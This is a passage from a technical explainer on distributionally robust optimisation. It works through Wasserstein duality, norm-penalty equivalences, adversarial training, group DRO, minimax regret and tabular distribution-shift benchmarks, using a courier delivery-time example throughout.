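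$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_i) = \max_z\;\{\ell(\theta;z) - \gamma\,c(z,z_i)\}.$$

The dual turns this back into a problem with a budget $\rho$ on the average transport cost:

$$\max_{Q:\,W_c(Q,\hat P_n)\le\rho} \mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;z)] \;=\; \min_{\gamma\ge0}\;\Big\{\gamma\rho + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)\Big\}.$$

This result holds for any continuous loss and transport cost. It replaces a search over distributions with a small search for each example and a single multiplier on the transport cost. It also avoids computing Wasserstein distances, which can be very hard when one of the distributions is continuous.

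For the courier firm, take squared loss and squared distance as the cost. Let $a = z_i-\theta$ be the gap between a record and the quote. Moving the record by $u$ minutes gives the adversary $(a+u)^2-\gamma u^2$. If $\gamma$ is 1 or less, he can gain without limit. Otherwise his best move is $u = a/(\gamma-1)$, away from the quote, and $\phi_\gamma = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma-1}a^2$. With $\hat R(\theta)$ for the average squared loss, the best price gives

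$$\min_{\gamma>1}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\frac{\gamma}{\gamma-1}\hat R(\theta)\Big\} = \Big(\sqrt{\hat R(\theta)}+\sqrt\rho\Big)^2.$$

At a quote of 14, the average loss is 64. With a budget of 4, the worst-case average loss is $(8+2)^2 = 100$. The Lagrange multiplier on the budget is then 5, and each record moves away from the quote by a quarter of its distance from the quote, so the 10s become 9s and the 30s become 34s. The average squared distance moved is $0.8\times1+0.2\times16=4$, which uses the whole budget, and the average loss is $0.8\times25+0.2\times400=100$.

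The cost has to grow at least as fast as the loss. If the firm used plain distance with squared loss, the adversary could move a tiny share of the deliveries an enormous distance within any budget, and the worst-case loss would be infinite.

### Norm penalties and the square-root lasso

In linear regression, moving an input by a vector $\Delta$ changes the prediction by $\theta\cdot\Delta$. Let the cost of the move be $\|\Delta\|_q^2$, and keep the labels fixed. A move of length 1 can change the prediction by at most $\|\theta\|_p$, where $\frac1p+\frac1q=1$. The adversary can therefore change the errors as he changed the delivery times, and the same calculation gives

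$$\max_{Q:\,W_c(Q,\hat P_n)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q\big[(y-\theta\cdot x)^2\big] = \Big(\sqrt{\hat R(\theta)}+\sqrt\rho\,\|\theta\|_p\Big)^2.$$

When $q=\infty$ and $p=1$, minimising this objective is the square-root lasso, an established regression method. Blanchet and colleagues stress that the match is exact. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor obtained the same objective, apart from a constant factor, by perturbing whole columns of the data table.

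The square root makes the penalty easier to set. If the firm recorded its delivery times in seconds instead of minutes, both terms inside the bracket would grow by a factor of 60, so the same $\rho$ would still work. A version that adds the penalty to the squared loss would need a new $\rho$, because the loss would grow by a factor of 3,600 and the penalty by a factor of only 60.

Other losses lead to a simpler penalty. Absolute error, the hinge loss and the logistic loss are Lipschitz with constant 1, which means that changing the prediction by 1 changes the loss by at most 1. With $\|\Delta\|_q$ as the cost, the worst-case loss is

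$$\hat R(\theta) + \rho\,\|\theta\|_p.$$

The worst-case loss can't be higher than this formula gives, because moving the data by $\rho$ on average changes the predictions by at most $\rho\|\theta\|_p$ on average. The adversary can get arbitrarily close to this limit by moving an ever smaller share of the data ever farther, into the region where the loss is steepest. For the hinge loss, the result is the penalty already derived for support vector machines from disturbed inputs, but it now holds even when a line separates the classes. Kuhn and colleagues show that the formula is exact if the loss is convex and the data can take any value, and report that it is also exact for some linear models with non-convex losses. If the inputs are bounded, as pixel values are, the formula may overstate the worst case.

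At a very large radius, the penalty outweighs the data. Kuhn and colleagues describe an example from investment, where the best portfolio tends towards an equal split among all the assets as the radius grows without limit. Equal weights have the smallest Euclidean norm of any weights that sum to one.

### Why the dual norm appears

The norm in the penalty is the dual of the norm in the cost. It equals the largest change in the prediction that one unit of movement can buy. Suppose a linear model has weights $\theta = (3, 4)$:

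| How the cost measures a move | Best move of size 1 | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in any feature ($q=\infty$) | Both features by 1 | $3+4=7$ |
| Straight-line distance ($q=2$) | First by 0.6, second by 0.8 | $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ |
| Sum of the changes ($q=1$) | Second feature by 1 | $\max(3,4)=4$ |

The first cost suits a modeller who expects every feature to drift a little, and it gives a lasso-type penalty. If the features share a limited total change, the third cost is more suitable. It penalises only the largest weight, so the fitted weights tend to be more evenly spread.

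For a nonlinear model, the gradient of the loss with respect to the data plays the part of the weights. For the 2-Wasserstein distance and a small radius $r$, the worst-case loss is approximately

$$\hat R(\theta) + r\,\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\hat P_n}\big[\|\nabla_z\ell(\theta;z)\|_*^2\big]},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. At the courier firm's quote of 14, the gradient is $2(z-14)$ and its root mean square is 16. A budget of 4 corresponds to $r=2$, so the approximation gives 96, close to the exact value of 100.

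Reweighting with a chi-square set penalises differences in loss between examples, whereas moving the data penalises how fast the loss changes as an example moves. At a quote of 20, every record has a loss of 100, so reweighting can't raise the average. An adversary with a budget of 4 for moving the data can raise the average to $(10+2)^2 = 144$.

The adversary is weaker if he may scatter each record but must keep its average position unchanged, because his moves then no longer line up with the existing errors. Under squared loss with the Euclidean norm, the worst-case loss becomes $\hat R(\theta)+\rho\|\theta\|_2^2$, which is the ridge regression objective. At the quote of 14, the same budget of 4 would raise the loss only to 68.

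### Neural networks and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that causes a model, such as a neural network, to misclassify it. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) shows a picture of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after imperceptible noise is added. It also describes stickers on a stop sign that leave it readable to people but can mislead a network.

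Adversarial training minimises the loss on such altered inputs. The fast gradient sign method, a common way to produce them, changes every pixel by the same amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, which is the best move in the first row of the table above. Adversarial training gives each example its own limit on movement, which corresponds to the Wasserstein distance with $p=\infty$. With a finite $p$, the limit applies to an average over all examples, so the adversary can leave some alone and move others farther.

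The exact penalties for linear models don't carry over to neural networks, and the search for the worst input is difficult too. Sinha and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and have a kink there. Their own method uses smooth units and fixes the price $\gamma$ instead of the budget. If the price is high enough, the payment for moving an input curves more sharply than the loss. The difference between the two then has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. Training works as follows:

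1. Draw a training example.
2. Move its input by gradient ascent to raise the loss minus the payment. Sinha and colleagues used 15 steps.
3. Change the model's settings to lower the loss on the moved example.
4. Go back to step 1.

Training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, about the same as other forms of adversarial training. For a non-convex loss, the theory guarantees convergence only to parameter values where the gradient is small.

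The dual also provides a certificate for the trained model. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, every radius $\rho$ satisfies

$$\max_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;z)] \;\le\; \gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)+\epsilon_n(t),$$

where $P$ is the distribution behind the training sample and $\epsilon_n(t)$ allows for sampling error. Leaving out that last term, the courier firm's certificate at a quote of 14 and a price of 5 is $5\rho+80$. For a budget of 4 this is 100, the exact worst case. For a budget of 9 it is 125, slightly above the true value of 121. The certificate is tightest at the budget that the adversary actually used during training.

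The sampling term shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ but also depends on the model's complexity. Sinha and colleagues concede that the term may be too large for practical use in security-critical applications, and they leave it out of their plots. The plots therefore show how tight the dual bound is, but not a usable guarantee for a large network.

In tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, all the methods classified at least 99% of the unaltered test images correctly. When the researchers attacked the images, every form of adversarial training did better than ERM. Sinha and colleagues' method did best against small changes but worse than other methods against large ones. Allowing large changes requires a low penalty for moving the data, and the single peak then disappears and the theory no longer applies. Even in the main experiment, the single-peak condition held for only 98% of the training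 images.

### When moving the data leaves the answer unchanged

Under squared loss, the worst-case average loss is $(\sqrt{\hat R(\theta)}+\sqrt\rho)^2$, which is lowest where the average loss on the training data, $\hat R(\theta)$, is lowest. The firm's robust quote is therefore 14 minutes for every budget $\rho$, the same as for ERM. A budget of 120 is enough to include the year in which half the parcels go to the remote district, but the Wasserstein set then also includes years with much shorter deliveries, as Delage and Ye's moment set does.

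With absolute loss and plain distance as the transport cost, the worst case is the average absolute error plus $\rho$, so the best quote is the median, 10 minutes. If the clerk had typed 3,000 instead of 30 both times, the quote would still be 10. A robust statistician wants this result from contaminated data, and here it comes from a min-max problem with no step that removes or discounts outliers.

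The protection comes from the absolute loss, which already gives the median under ERM. The Wasserstein set only adds the same constant to the loss of every possible quote. Other sets can remove that protection. With absolute loss and CVaR over the worst fifth of its records, the firm would quote 20 minutes using the original data and 1,505 minutes using the data with the typing errors. Whether a robust optimiser resists outliers therefore depends on both the loss and the set.

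Both unchanged answers also rely on unrestricted movement. Suppose every delivery must take between 10 and 30 minutes, and the firm uses squared loss with plain distance as the cost. For any quote below 20, the adversary does most damage by turning 10-minute deliveries into 30-minute ones. A radius of 2 minutes lets him do this to a tenth of all deliveries, which raises the remote share to 30% and the robust quote to 16. Under absolute loss, the quote remains 10 for any radius below 6, because most deliveries are still short.

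### Distances based on kernels

Another way to compare two distributions is to look for a function whose averages under them differ as much as possible:

$$D_{\mathcal F}(Q,P) = \max_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\big\{\mathbb E_Q[f(z)]-\mathbb E_P[f(z)]\big\}.$$

The family $\mathcal F$ determines the distance. It is the Wasserstein distance if $\mathcal F$ contains the functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance, and total variation if $\mathcal F$ contains the functions with values between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. Kernel-based DRO takes $\mathcal F$ from a kernel, a function $k(z,z')$ that measures how similar two points are, and the resulting distance is the maximum mean discrepancy. Blanchet and colleagues note that some kernels also give sets based on moments.

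With the kernel $k(z,z')=e^{-(z-z')^2/200}$, the discrepancy between a distribution that always gives $z$ and one that always gives $z'$ is $\sqrt{2-2k(z,z')}$. A gap of 1 minute counts as 0.10, a gap of 20 minutes as 1.32, and a gap of 300 minutes as 1.41, practically the maximum. So 31 is close to 30 under this discrepancy, but a very long gap counts barely more than a long one. An adversary can move a small share of the delivery times as far as he likes with almost no further increase in the discrepancy, so squared loss has an infinite worst case unless delivery times have an upper limit.

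### Reweighting and moving at once

Real shifts can change both how common cases are and what they look like. For example, the remote district may grow in the same year as the roadworks. *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues, 2023) combines both changes in one transport problem by giving every data point a weight $w$ as an extra coordinate. All weights start at 1. The adversary maximises the average of $w\,\ell(\theta;v)$ by changing a point's value $v$, its weight or both, provided that the weights still average 1.

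The costs of the two kinds of change decide which uncertainty set results:

| Changing a value | Changing a weight | Uncertainty set |
|---|---|---|
| Costs $c(v,v')$ | Infinitely expensive | Wasserstein |
| Infinitely expensive | Costs $f(w)$ | f-divergence |
| Costs $w\,c(v,v')$ | Costs $f(w)$ | Both kinds of change |

A different construction recovers sets based on the Sinkhorn discrepancy, which is optimal transport with an added penalty that favours spreading each point's mass over many destinations.

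The two kinds of change reinforce each other. At a quote of 14, raising the remote share from 20% to 28% increases the average loss from 64 to 83.2. Moving the 30s to 32 instead increases it to 77.6. Doing both increases it to 102.2, rather than the 96.8 that the two separate increases would give, because the extra weight falls on deliveries that now have a higher loss. The mixed cost accounts for this by making the cost of moving a point increase with its weight.

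The combined problem has a dual much like the earlier one, with an extra multiplier that keeps the average weight at 1. This dual holds whenever the starting distribution is discrete, as it is for every training sample. For continuous distributions, the proof also requires either that values and weights stay within bounds or that the loss grows slowly enough compared with the cost. Blanchet, Kuhn and their co-authors conjecture that the dual can fail without such conditions. *Repair-Based Duality for Distributionally Robust Optimization via Conditional-Moment Optimal Transport* (2026) continues the work on duality for such sets.

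## Does the worst-case guarantee help under real shifts?

The DRO guarantee leaves open whether the robust model will beat ERM on the one distribution that actually arrives. For subpopulation shift, Kim and colleagues prove an identity that shows when there is anything to gain. For a fixed model,

$$R_{\text{test}} - R_{\text{train}} = d\,(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,A.$$

Here $d$ is the total-variation distance between the old and new group shares, and $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest group losses. $A$ lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the shares move towards groups with high losses. At the courier firm's quote of 14 minutes, the loss is 256 in the remote district and 16 in the other. If the remote share grows from 20% to 50%, the average loss rises by $0.3\times240\times1 = 72$, from 64 to 136. If the remote share shrinks instead, $A$ is −1 and the average loss falls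 without any protection.

### Worst-case error rates

Classifiers usually train on a smooth loss, but their users care about the error rate, which is the average of a loss that equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that the worst-case error rate over an f-divergence set ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate. Let $R(\theta)$ be the ordinary error rate of a classifier and $R_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$ its worst-case error rate. If $R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1) < 1$, then

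$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1) < R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2) \iff R(\theta_1) < R(\theta_2).$$

If the adversary can push a classifier's error rate to 100%, it can do the same to every classifier with an equal or higher ordinary error rate, so these classifiers all have the same worst-case error rate. The theorem also holds for error rates on a finite sample and for any type of classifier.

The reason is that all mistakes have the same loss, so the adversary has no cause to prefer one mistake to another. For the chi-square set, the formula for mean plus spread becomes

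$$R_{\text{adv}} = R + \sqrt{2r\,R(1-R)}$$

until it reaches 100%. Only the overall error rate $R$ appears in it. Where the mistakes fall makes no difference.

Suppose the courier firm compares two classifiers that predict whether a parcel will arrive damaged. A fifth of its parcels go to the remote district, and the radius is 0.02.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in the nearby district | 0% | 12% |
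| Error rate in the remote district | 50% | 12% |
| Overall error rate | 10% | 12% |
| Worst case over the chi-square set | 16% | 18.5% |
| Error rate if half the parcels are remote | 25% | 12% |

Both the ordinary and the worst-case error rates are lower for A, although A would be much worse if the remote district grew. A firm that tuned its classifier by the worst-case error rate would make the same choices as a firm that used the ordinary error rate.

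This theorem does not cover training, which uses a smooth loss. Hu and colleagues prove a second result for common losses such as the logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses. If the learner knows the training distribution exactly and can choose any classifier, DRO has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. Suppose 70% of cases with a given input have label 1 and 30% have label 2. If the classifier scores both labels equally, they have the same loss, so the adversary multiplies their weights by the same factor. Label 1 still outweighs label 2, so the classifier still moves towards label 1, although DRO can make the prediction less confident.

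With limited data and a limited class of models, the result is weaker. Every point where DRO training can stop is also a point where ERM can stop with a steeper loss, meaning one that grows faster where the loss is already high. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, for example, the adversary's weights are proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$. The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin, which is positive for a correct prediction. When $\lambda = 1$, multiplying the slope of this loss by $e^{\ell} = 1+e^{-m}$ gives $-e^{-m}$, the slope of the exponential loss $e^{-m}$. DRO with the logistic loss then behaves like ERM with the exponential loss, which is already in common use for classification. Hu and colleagues warn that steeper losses are more sensitive to outliers.

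DRO can still help with classification despite these results. A linear classifier usually can't match the best prediction for every input, so a steeper loss can lead it to a different boundary, and Duchi and Namkoong found better accuracy on rare classes. But the worst-case guarantee applies to the smooth loss and does not carry over to the error rate. This objection does not apply to regression when training and evaluation use the same loss, as they often do. The courier firm's robust quotes, for example, lower its worst expected squared loss.

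### Tying the weights together

Hu and colleagues trace the problem to the adversary's freedom to reweight each example separately. Their remedy is to make him reweight whole groups. The user sorts the training data into groups $z$, such as class labels, subtypes of a disease, or the places where people collected the data. The adversary may change the share of each group, within an f-divergence budget $\delta$, but not the distribution inside it. With $f(t) = (t-1)^2$ and a small budget, the worst case is

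$$R(\theta) + \sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_z p(z)\,\big(R_z(\theta) - R(\theta)\big)^2},$$

where $p(z)$ is the share of group $z$ and $R_z$ its error rate. The second term is the spread of error rates between groups. For the two damage classifiers, with districts as groups and a budget equivalent to the earlier radius, the worst case is 14% for A and 12% for B, so the firm now prefers B. Group DRO goes further and allows any mix of the groups.

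Hu and colleagues compared ERM, ordinary f-divergence DRO and the grouped version on eight datasets, using linear models and 50 random splits of each. One task was to predict high incomes from census records, with the two classes as the groups. ERM had an error rate of 15.3%, which rose to 30.4% under the worst allowed change in class shares. Ordinary DRO had almost the same rates, 15.4% and 30.4%. The grouped version had a higher error rate, 18.7%, but its worst-case rate was only 19.1%. It had the lowest worst-case error rate on seven of the eight datasets and practically tied with ERM on the eighth. In four further tests with subclasses as groups, the grouped version was best every time, and ordinary DRO was worse than ERM every time.

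When the models were evaluated by the smooth loss, each method did best on the objective it had minimised, so the optimiser does not explain the poor results of ordinary DRO. The grouped version did well partly because the test allowed the same groups and the same budget as the training. These experiments show that the choice of set matters, but they can't show that a user will choose the right groups.

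### Models that fit every example

Sagawa and colleagues had found that when a large network fits all its training data, group DRO has no high losses to act on. Zhai and colleagues argued in 2022 that the problem is more fundamental, because reweighting during training may not change the final model at all.

A linear model with more settings than the data can determine shows how this happens. Suppose the courier firm predicts delivery times as a base time $\theta_0$ plus an adjustment for each district, $\theta_1$ for the nearby one and $\theta_2$ for the remote one. Many combinations fit all ten records perfectly. Training starts with every setting at zero. Each nearby record changes $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ by equal amounts, and each remote record changes $\theta_0$ and $\theta_2$ by equal amounts. Therefore $\theta_0 = \theta_1 + \theta_2$ throughout training, whatever weights the records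 have. Only one perfect fit satisfies this condition:

$$\theta_0 = 13.3, \qquad \theta_1 = -3.3, \qquad \theta_2 = 16.7.$$

The model predicts 10 minutes nearby, 30 minutes in the remote district, and 13.3 minutes in a new district for which it has no adjustment. ERM and a method that gives the remote records ten times their usual weight both reach this model, because the weights change only the path that training takes.

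The argument assumes that the model can fit every example, that both methods start from the same parameters and take small enough steps, and that the weights settle at positive values. The last condition fails if the adversary eventually gives some examples no weight. The extension to neural networks also assumes that the networks are so wide that they behave almost like linear models during training. Adding a weak penalty on the parameters does not make reweighting effective if the model still fits the training data almost perfectly.

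Real networks only partly match this prediction. Sagawa and colleagues found that, under standard training, group DRO gave no gain on CelebA but a large one on Waterbirds. Strong regularisation or early stopping avoids the problem by preventing a perfect fit. There is little theoretical support for expecting loss weights alone to protect rare groups in a large network trained to near-zero loss.

### Groups that are hard to predict

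A group can have a high loss because the model fits it poorly or because its outcomes are unpredictable. DRO treats both cases the same way, although a better model can help only in the first.

Suppose nearby deliveries always take 10 minutes, while half the remote ones take 10 minutes and half take 50. The mean in the remote district is still 30, but even the best quote there has an expected squared loss of 400. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose comparing regrets instead of losses. The regret of a model under a distribution $P$ is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any available model could achieve:

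$$\text{Regret}_P(\theta) = \mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta; x,y)] - \min_{\theta'} \mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta'; x,y)].$$

Minimax regret optimisation chooses the model whose highest regret over the uncertainty set is lowest.

| Method | Quote (minutes) | Loss nearby | Loss in remote district | Regret nearby | Regret in remote district |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | 30 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 20 | 100 | 500 | 100 | 100 |

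DRO gives the remote district its ideal quote, but that quote is 20 minutes too late for every nearby customer. It lowers the remote district's loss by only a fifth, because most of that loss comes from variation that no single quote can remove. Minimax regret first subtracts this unavoidable loss of 400 and treats the two districts equally.

Agarwal and Zhang's own example has the same structure. One distribution always gives 0.1, and the other gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner must choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as a single estimate of both means. DRO chooses 0.6, with a worst regret of 0.21, because the noisy distribution determines the worst-case loss. Minimax regret chooses 0.3, with a worst regret of 0.03.

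Agarwal and Zhang also give a case that favours DRO, with three models and two distributions. The first model has a loss of 0.5 under the first distribution and 0.9 under the second. The second model has a very slightly higher loss under the first distribution but a loss of 0.4 under the second. The third has no loss under the first distribution and a loss of 1 under the second. Because of the third model, the other two each have a regret of about 0.5 under the first distribution. Minimax regret picks the first model because its regret there is very slightly lower, even though its loss under the second distribution is 0.9 rather than 0.4. DRO picks the second model, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice.

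The choice between them depends on what the user wants to limit. An insurer that must survive its worst year cares about the total loss, including the unpredictable part. A service that wants to treat its customers fairly may care more about how far each group's result is from the best it could have had.

Minimax regret is also more demanding to optimise, because it requires the best achievable loss for every distribution in the set. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm repeatedly solves weighted ERM problems, and the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of distributions and to the square of the number of examples. If no distribution in the set multiplies an example's training probability by more than $B$, the learned model's worst regret exceeds the lowest possible worst regret by at most order $B/\sqrt n$ for bounded, Lipschitz losses. With squared loss and a convex class of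 models, the excess falls faster, as $B/n$. A rare group makes $B$ large, so the learner still needs plenty of data.

### How large a shift to prepare for

The remaining theoretical problem is how to choose the radius. Earlier theory gave little help, because its bounds either assumed no shift or concerned the worst distribution in the set. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, August 2026) gives bounds on the loss under the actual test distribution.

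They measure the excess loss, which is the regret under the test distribution. Let $D$ be the Wasserstein distance between the training and test distributions, with plain distance as the transport cost, and let $L$ be the most that any available decision's loss can change per unit of movement in the data. For ERM, the excess loss is at most

$$L D + (J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{test}}) + \text{a term of order } 1/\sqrt n,$$

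where $J_{\text{train}}$ and $J_{\text{test}}$ are the lowest achievable expected losses under the two distributions. For DRO with radius $r$, the first term changes and a new one appears:

$$L\max(0,\,D-r) + \Lambda_r + (J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{test}}) + \text{a term of order } 1/\sqrt n.$$

The first term covers the part of the shift that lies outside the set, and it is zero once the radius reaches $D$. The second term, $\Lambda_r$, covers the loss that protection can add. It measures how much an adversary with radius $r$ could raise the loss of the best decision for the training distribution, and it grows with $r$. The bounds require the data and the loss to stay within fixed limits.

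An adversary with radius $r$ can raise the loss by at most $Lr$. If the adversary can raise it by that full amount, DRO's bound is never lower than ERM's. DRO's bound is lower only when the best decision for the training data is less sensitive to shifts in the data than the most sensitive decision available.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with the loss $|1-xz|$, where the learner chooses $x$ between 0 and 1. In training, $z$ is always 1, so ERM chooses $x=1$. DRO makes the same choice for every radius below 1, so increasing the radius within that range changes only the guarantee. If $z$ becomes 3, both methods have a loss of 2.

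Robust satisficing, which Long and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the radius with an acceptable loss $\tau$. It finds the decision with the smallest $k$ such that, for every distribution $Q$,

$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta; x,y)] \le \tau + k\,W(Q,\hat P_n),$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. The user states how much loss is tolerable on the training data, and the method makes the loss grow as slowly as possible as the distribution moves away. In the example above, accepting a training loss of 0.6 leads to $x = 0.4$. The loss is then only 0.2 when $z$ becomes 3, but it is 0.6 if $z$ stays at 1.

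Suppose every delivery by the courier firm takes between 10 and 30 minutes. ERM has a squared loss of 64 on the records, so the tolerance is $\tau - 64$.

| Tolerance | Quote (minutes) | $k$ (extra loss per minute of distance) | Loss if 20% are remote | Loss if 50% are remote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 12 | 64 | 136 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 68 | 116 |
| 16 | 18 | 4 | 80 | 104 |
| 36 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

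DRO with a radius of 2 minutes also gives a quote of 16. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, for convex problems, the two methods can always produce the same decisions if the user matches $\tau$ to the radius. In practice, the choice between them depends on whether the user is better able to specify $\tau$ or the radius.

If the user knows the size of the shift but not its direction, DRO has the smaller of the two bounds, because the user can set its radius to the known size and the uncertainty set then covers the whole shift. If the user knows the direction but has to guess the size, robust satisficing has the smaller bound when the guess is far enough below the true size. When the guess is right or too high, we can't rank the two methods by their bounds.

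Suppose the firm knows that the remote district is growing and guesses a share of 30%. That future is 2 minutes from the records, so the DRO quote is 16. For robust satisficing, Li and colleagues set $\tau$ to the loss that the ERM decision would have in the guessed future, which is 88 here and gives a quote of 18.9. If the true share is 50%, the loss is 116 for DRO and 101 for robust satisficing. If it is 30%, as the firm guessed, the losses are 84 and 92. In this example, growth of the remote district is also the shift the adversary would choose. Li and colleagues note that DRO may do better in such a case.

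They found a similar pattern in a stock-planning problem with rising demand. When early orders were cheap, robust satisficing had lower total costs if the planner greatly underestimated the rise. This advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and it reversed when the planner overestimated the rise. All these rules assume some knowledge of the shift. Without it, the user can at least plot the trade-off between ordinary error and the spread between groups. Hu and colleagues suggest estimating both by cross-validation, then raising the budget for as long as the loss in ordinary accuracy seems worth it.

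### Fifteen shifts in tabular data

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) tests these methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks that use real tables from medicine, finance, education and public policy. The test cases come from a different part of the population than the training cases, such as other schools, another region, or patients with another type of insurance. The benchmark includes only tasks on which well-tuned boosted trees, a standard method for tables, lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy under the shift. The loss ranged from 1.3 percentage points for predicting income in another region to 34.5 points for predicting whether pupils at other schools would answer their next question correctly.

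The shifts are mixtures of covariate, label and concept shift. Of these, label shift had the clearest connection with the loss of accuracy. The change in label frequencies had a correlation of about 0.7 with the change in accuracy. Accuracy on the original population and the change in label frequencies together explained 99% of the variation in test accuracy.

Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods, including chi-square DRO, CVaR and group DRO, and tried 100 combinations of settings for each method on each task. No method consistently beat boosted trees. On the ten tasks with several training populations, the robust methods lowered accuracy on the original population without raising it on the new one, which narrowed the gap between the two. Methods designed for label shift often lowered accuracy on both populations.

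This is strong evidence against routinely replacing ERM with DRO on tabular data, but the comparison put DRO at a disadvantage in three ways. The DRO methods trained plain neural networks, while the best baselines were tree-based models. The researchers also chose all settings by accuracy on the original population, which tends to rule out conservative models. They had a practical reason for this, since a user with no data from the new population can't tune on it. Group DRO's guarantee covers new mixtures of the training populations, so it did not apply to TableShift's test populations, which were absent from training.

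### Moving a model between American states

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, used a much larger collection of shifts. They trained models on census data from one part of the United States and tested them on another, for three tasks: predicting income, whether someone has moved house, and whether they have public health insurance. This gave 7,650 pairs of training and test locations. They mainly studied concept shift, but changes in the inputs also reduced accuracy.

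Zeng and colleagues compared 22 algorithms, including DRO with Kullback-Leibler, chi-square, CVaR, Wasserstein and combined sets. The strongest competitor turned each row of the table into a sentence, used a language model to convert the sentence into a list of numbers, and trained a small network on those numbers by ordinary methods, with no uncertainty set. They counted how often each method came first, using only the pairs where the winner led by more than one percentage point. The language-model method won 85% of these pairs on income, 78% on moving house and 45% on health insurance. The other methods, including all five forms of DRO, shared the rest.

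Retraining the small network on 32 labelled examples from the new state raised these figures to 86%, 86% and 56%. In the 500 worst pairs for health insurance, the extra examples improved performance by 5.4 percentage points on average, compared with 1.2 points over all pairs. An uncertainty set drawn around one state's data contains no information about how the relation between inputs and labels differs in another state, and even a few labelled examples from that state provide some. But the comparison assumes that such examples are available, and even the version without retraining used 32 of them to choose its settings.

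### Worst-group accuracy with tabular foundation models

In October 2026, Kim and colleagues published a comparison aimed at subpopulation shift, which group-based methods are meant to handle. It covers five datasets, on income, bank marketing, credit default, online shopping and taxi journeys, and six settings that use census incomes from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. In three of these six settings, the model is trained on one state and tested on another, so the relation between inputs and labels may also change.

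For each yes-or-no attribute, such as sex or marital status, the researchers form four groups by combining it with the label. The mean score gives these four groups equal weight, so it is not ordinary accuracy. The worst score is the lowest of the four accuracies for each attribute, averaged over attributes. In the five datasets, the shift comes from weighting the groups equally at test time, not from testing on a new population.

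The comparison includes tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables. Such a model makes predictions for a new table by looking at labelled examples from it, without further training. The table gives averages in per cent:

| Method | Five datasets: mean | Five datasets: worst | Census income: mean | Census income: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, ERM | 72.1 | 44.7 | 77.5 | 63.2 |
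| Chi-square DRO | 70.0 | 47.8 | 74.6 | 62.9 |
| CVaR | 69.1 | 45.6 | 74.8 | 63.6 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 72.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 65.2 |
| TabPFN-3, no adaptation | 73.8 | 47.9 | 78.9 | 65.5 |
| TabPFN-3, DRO on estimated groups | 79.3 | 72.6 | 78.9 | 69.7 |
| Group DRO, true groups | 76.5 | 71.8 | 79.4 | 77.0 |
| TabICL, examples balanced by true group | 80.0 | 72.0 | 79.7 | 76.1 |

Chi-square DRO raised the worst score on the five datasets by 3.1 points and lowered the mean score by 2.1. It improved the worst score on four of the datasets, but not on census incomes. The evidence for even this small gain is weak, because Kim and colleagues copied the chi-square and CVaR results from an earlier study but ran the plain network themselves. The foundation model TabPFN-3 matched chi-square DRO's worst score without robust training and had a higher mean. Its successor, TabPFN-3.5, had a worst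 score of 49.3%. Better general-purpose models have therefore brought only small improvements for the worst groups.

Changing the uncertainty set made a far larger difference. Kim and colleagues adapted TabPFN-3 by training only 8,320 of its parameters, 0.016% of the total, which control how much attention each labelled example receives. They grouped the training examples by label and by similarity in the model's internal representations, then minimised the loss of the worst group. This raised the worst score from 47.9% to 72.6%. Training the same parameters by ERM gave 47.3%. A chi-square set that reweighted individual examples gave 47.2% at its mildest robust setting and about 37% at its strongest ones. All three methods trained the same parameters of the same model, so this is the most direct evidence that grouping the weights helps, as Hu and colleagues had argued.

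A simulation suggests that the adaptation works by shifting the model's attention towards labelled examples from the test case's own group. For a typical test case from a minority group, the model placed 23% of its attention on these examples before the adaptation and 56% afterwards.

Worst-case training may matter less than balancing the groups. Without any worst-case training, TabICL, another foundation model, had a worst score of 72.0% when it received examples balanced by true group. Fine-tuning TabPFN-3 with only the classes weighted equally gave 48.4%, so class balance does not explain the gains.

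Estimated groups can also be wrong. Dividing each class into eight clusters instead of two lowered the worst score on the five datasets from 72.6% to 61.4%. On census incomes within Massachusetts, the adaptation reduced TabPFN-3's worst score from 77.0% to 70.9%. The same method with the true groups raised it to 79.3%.

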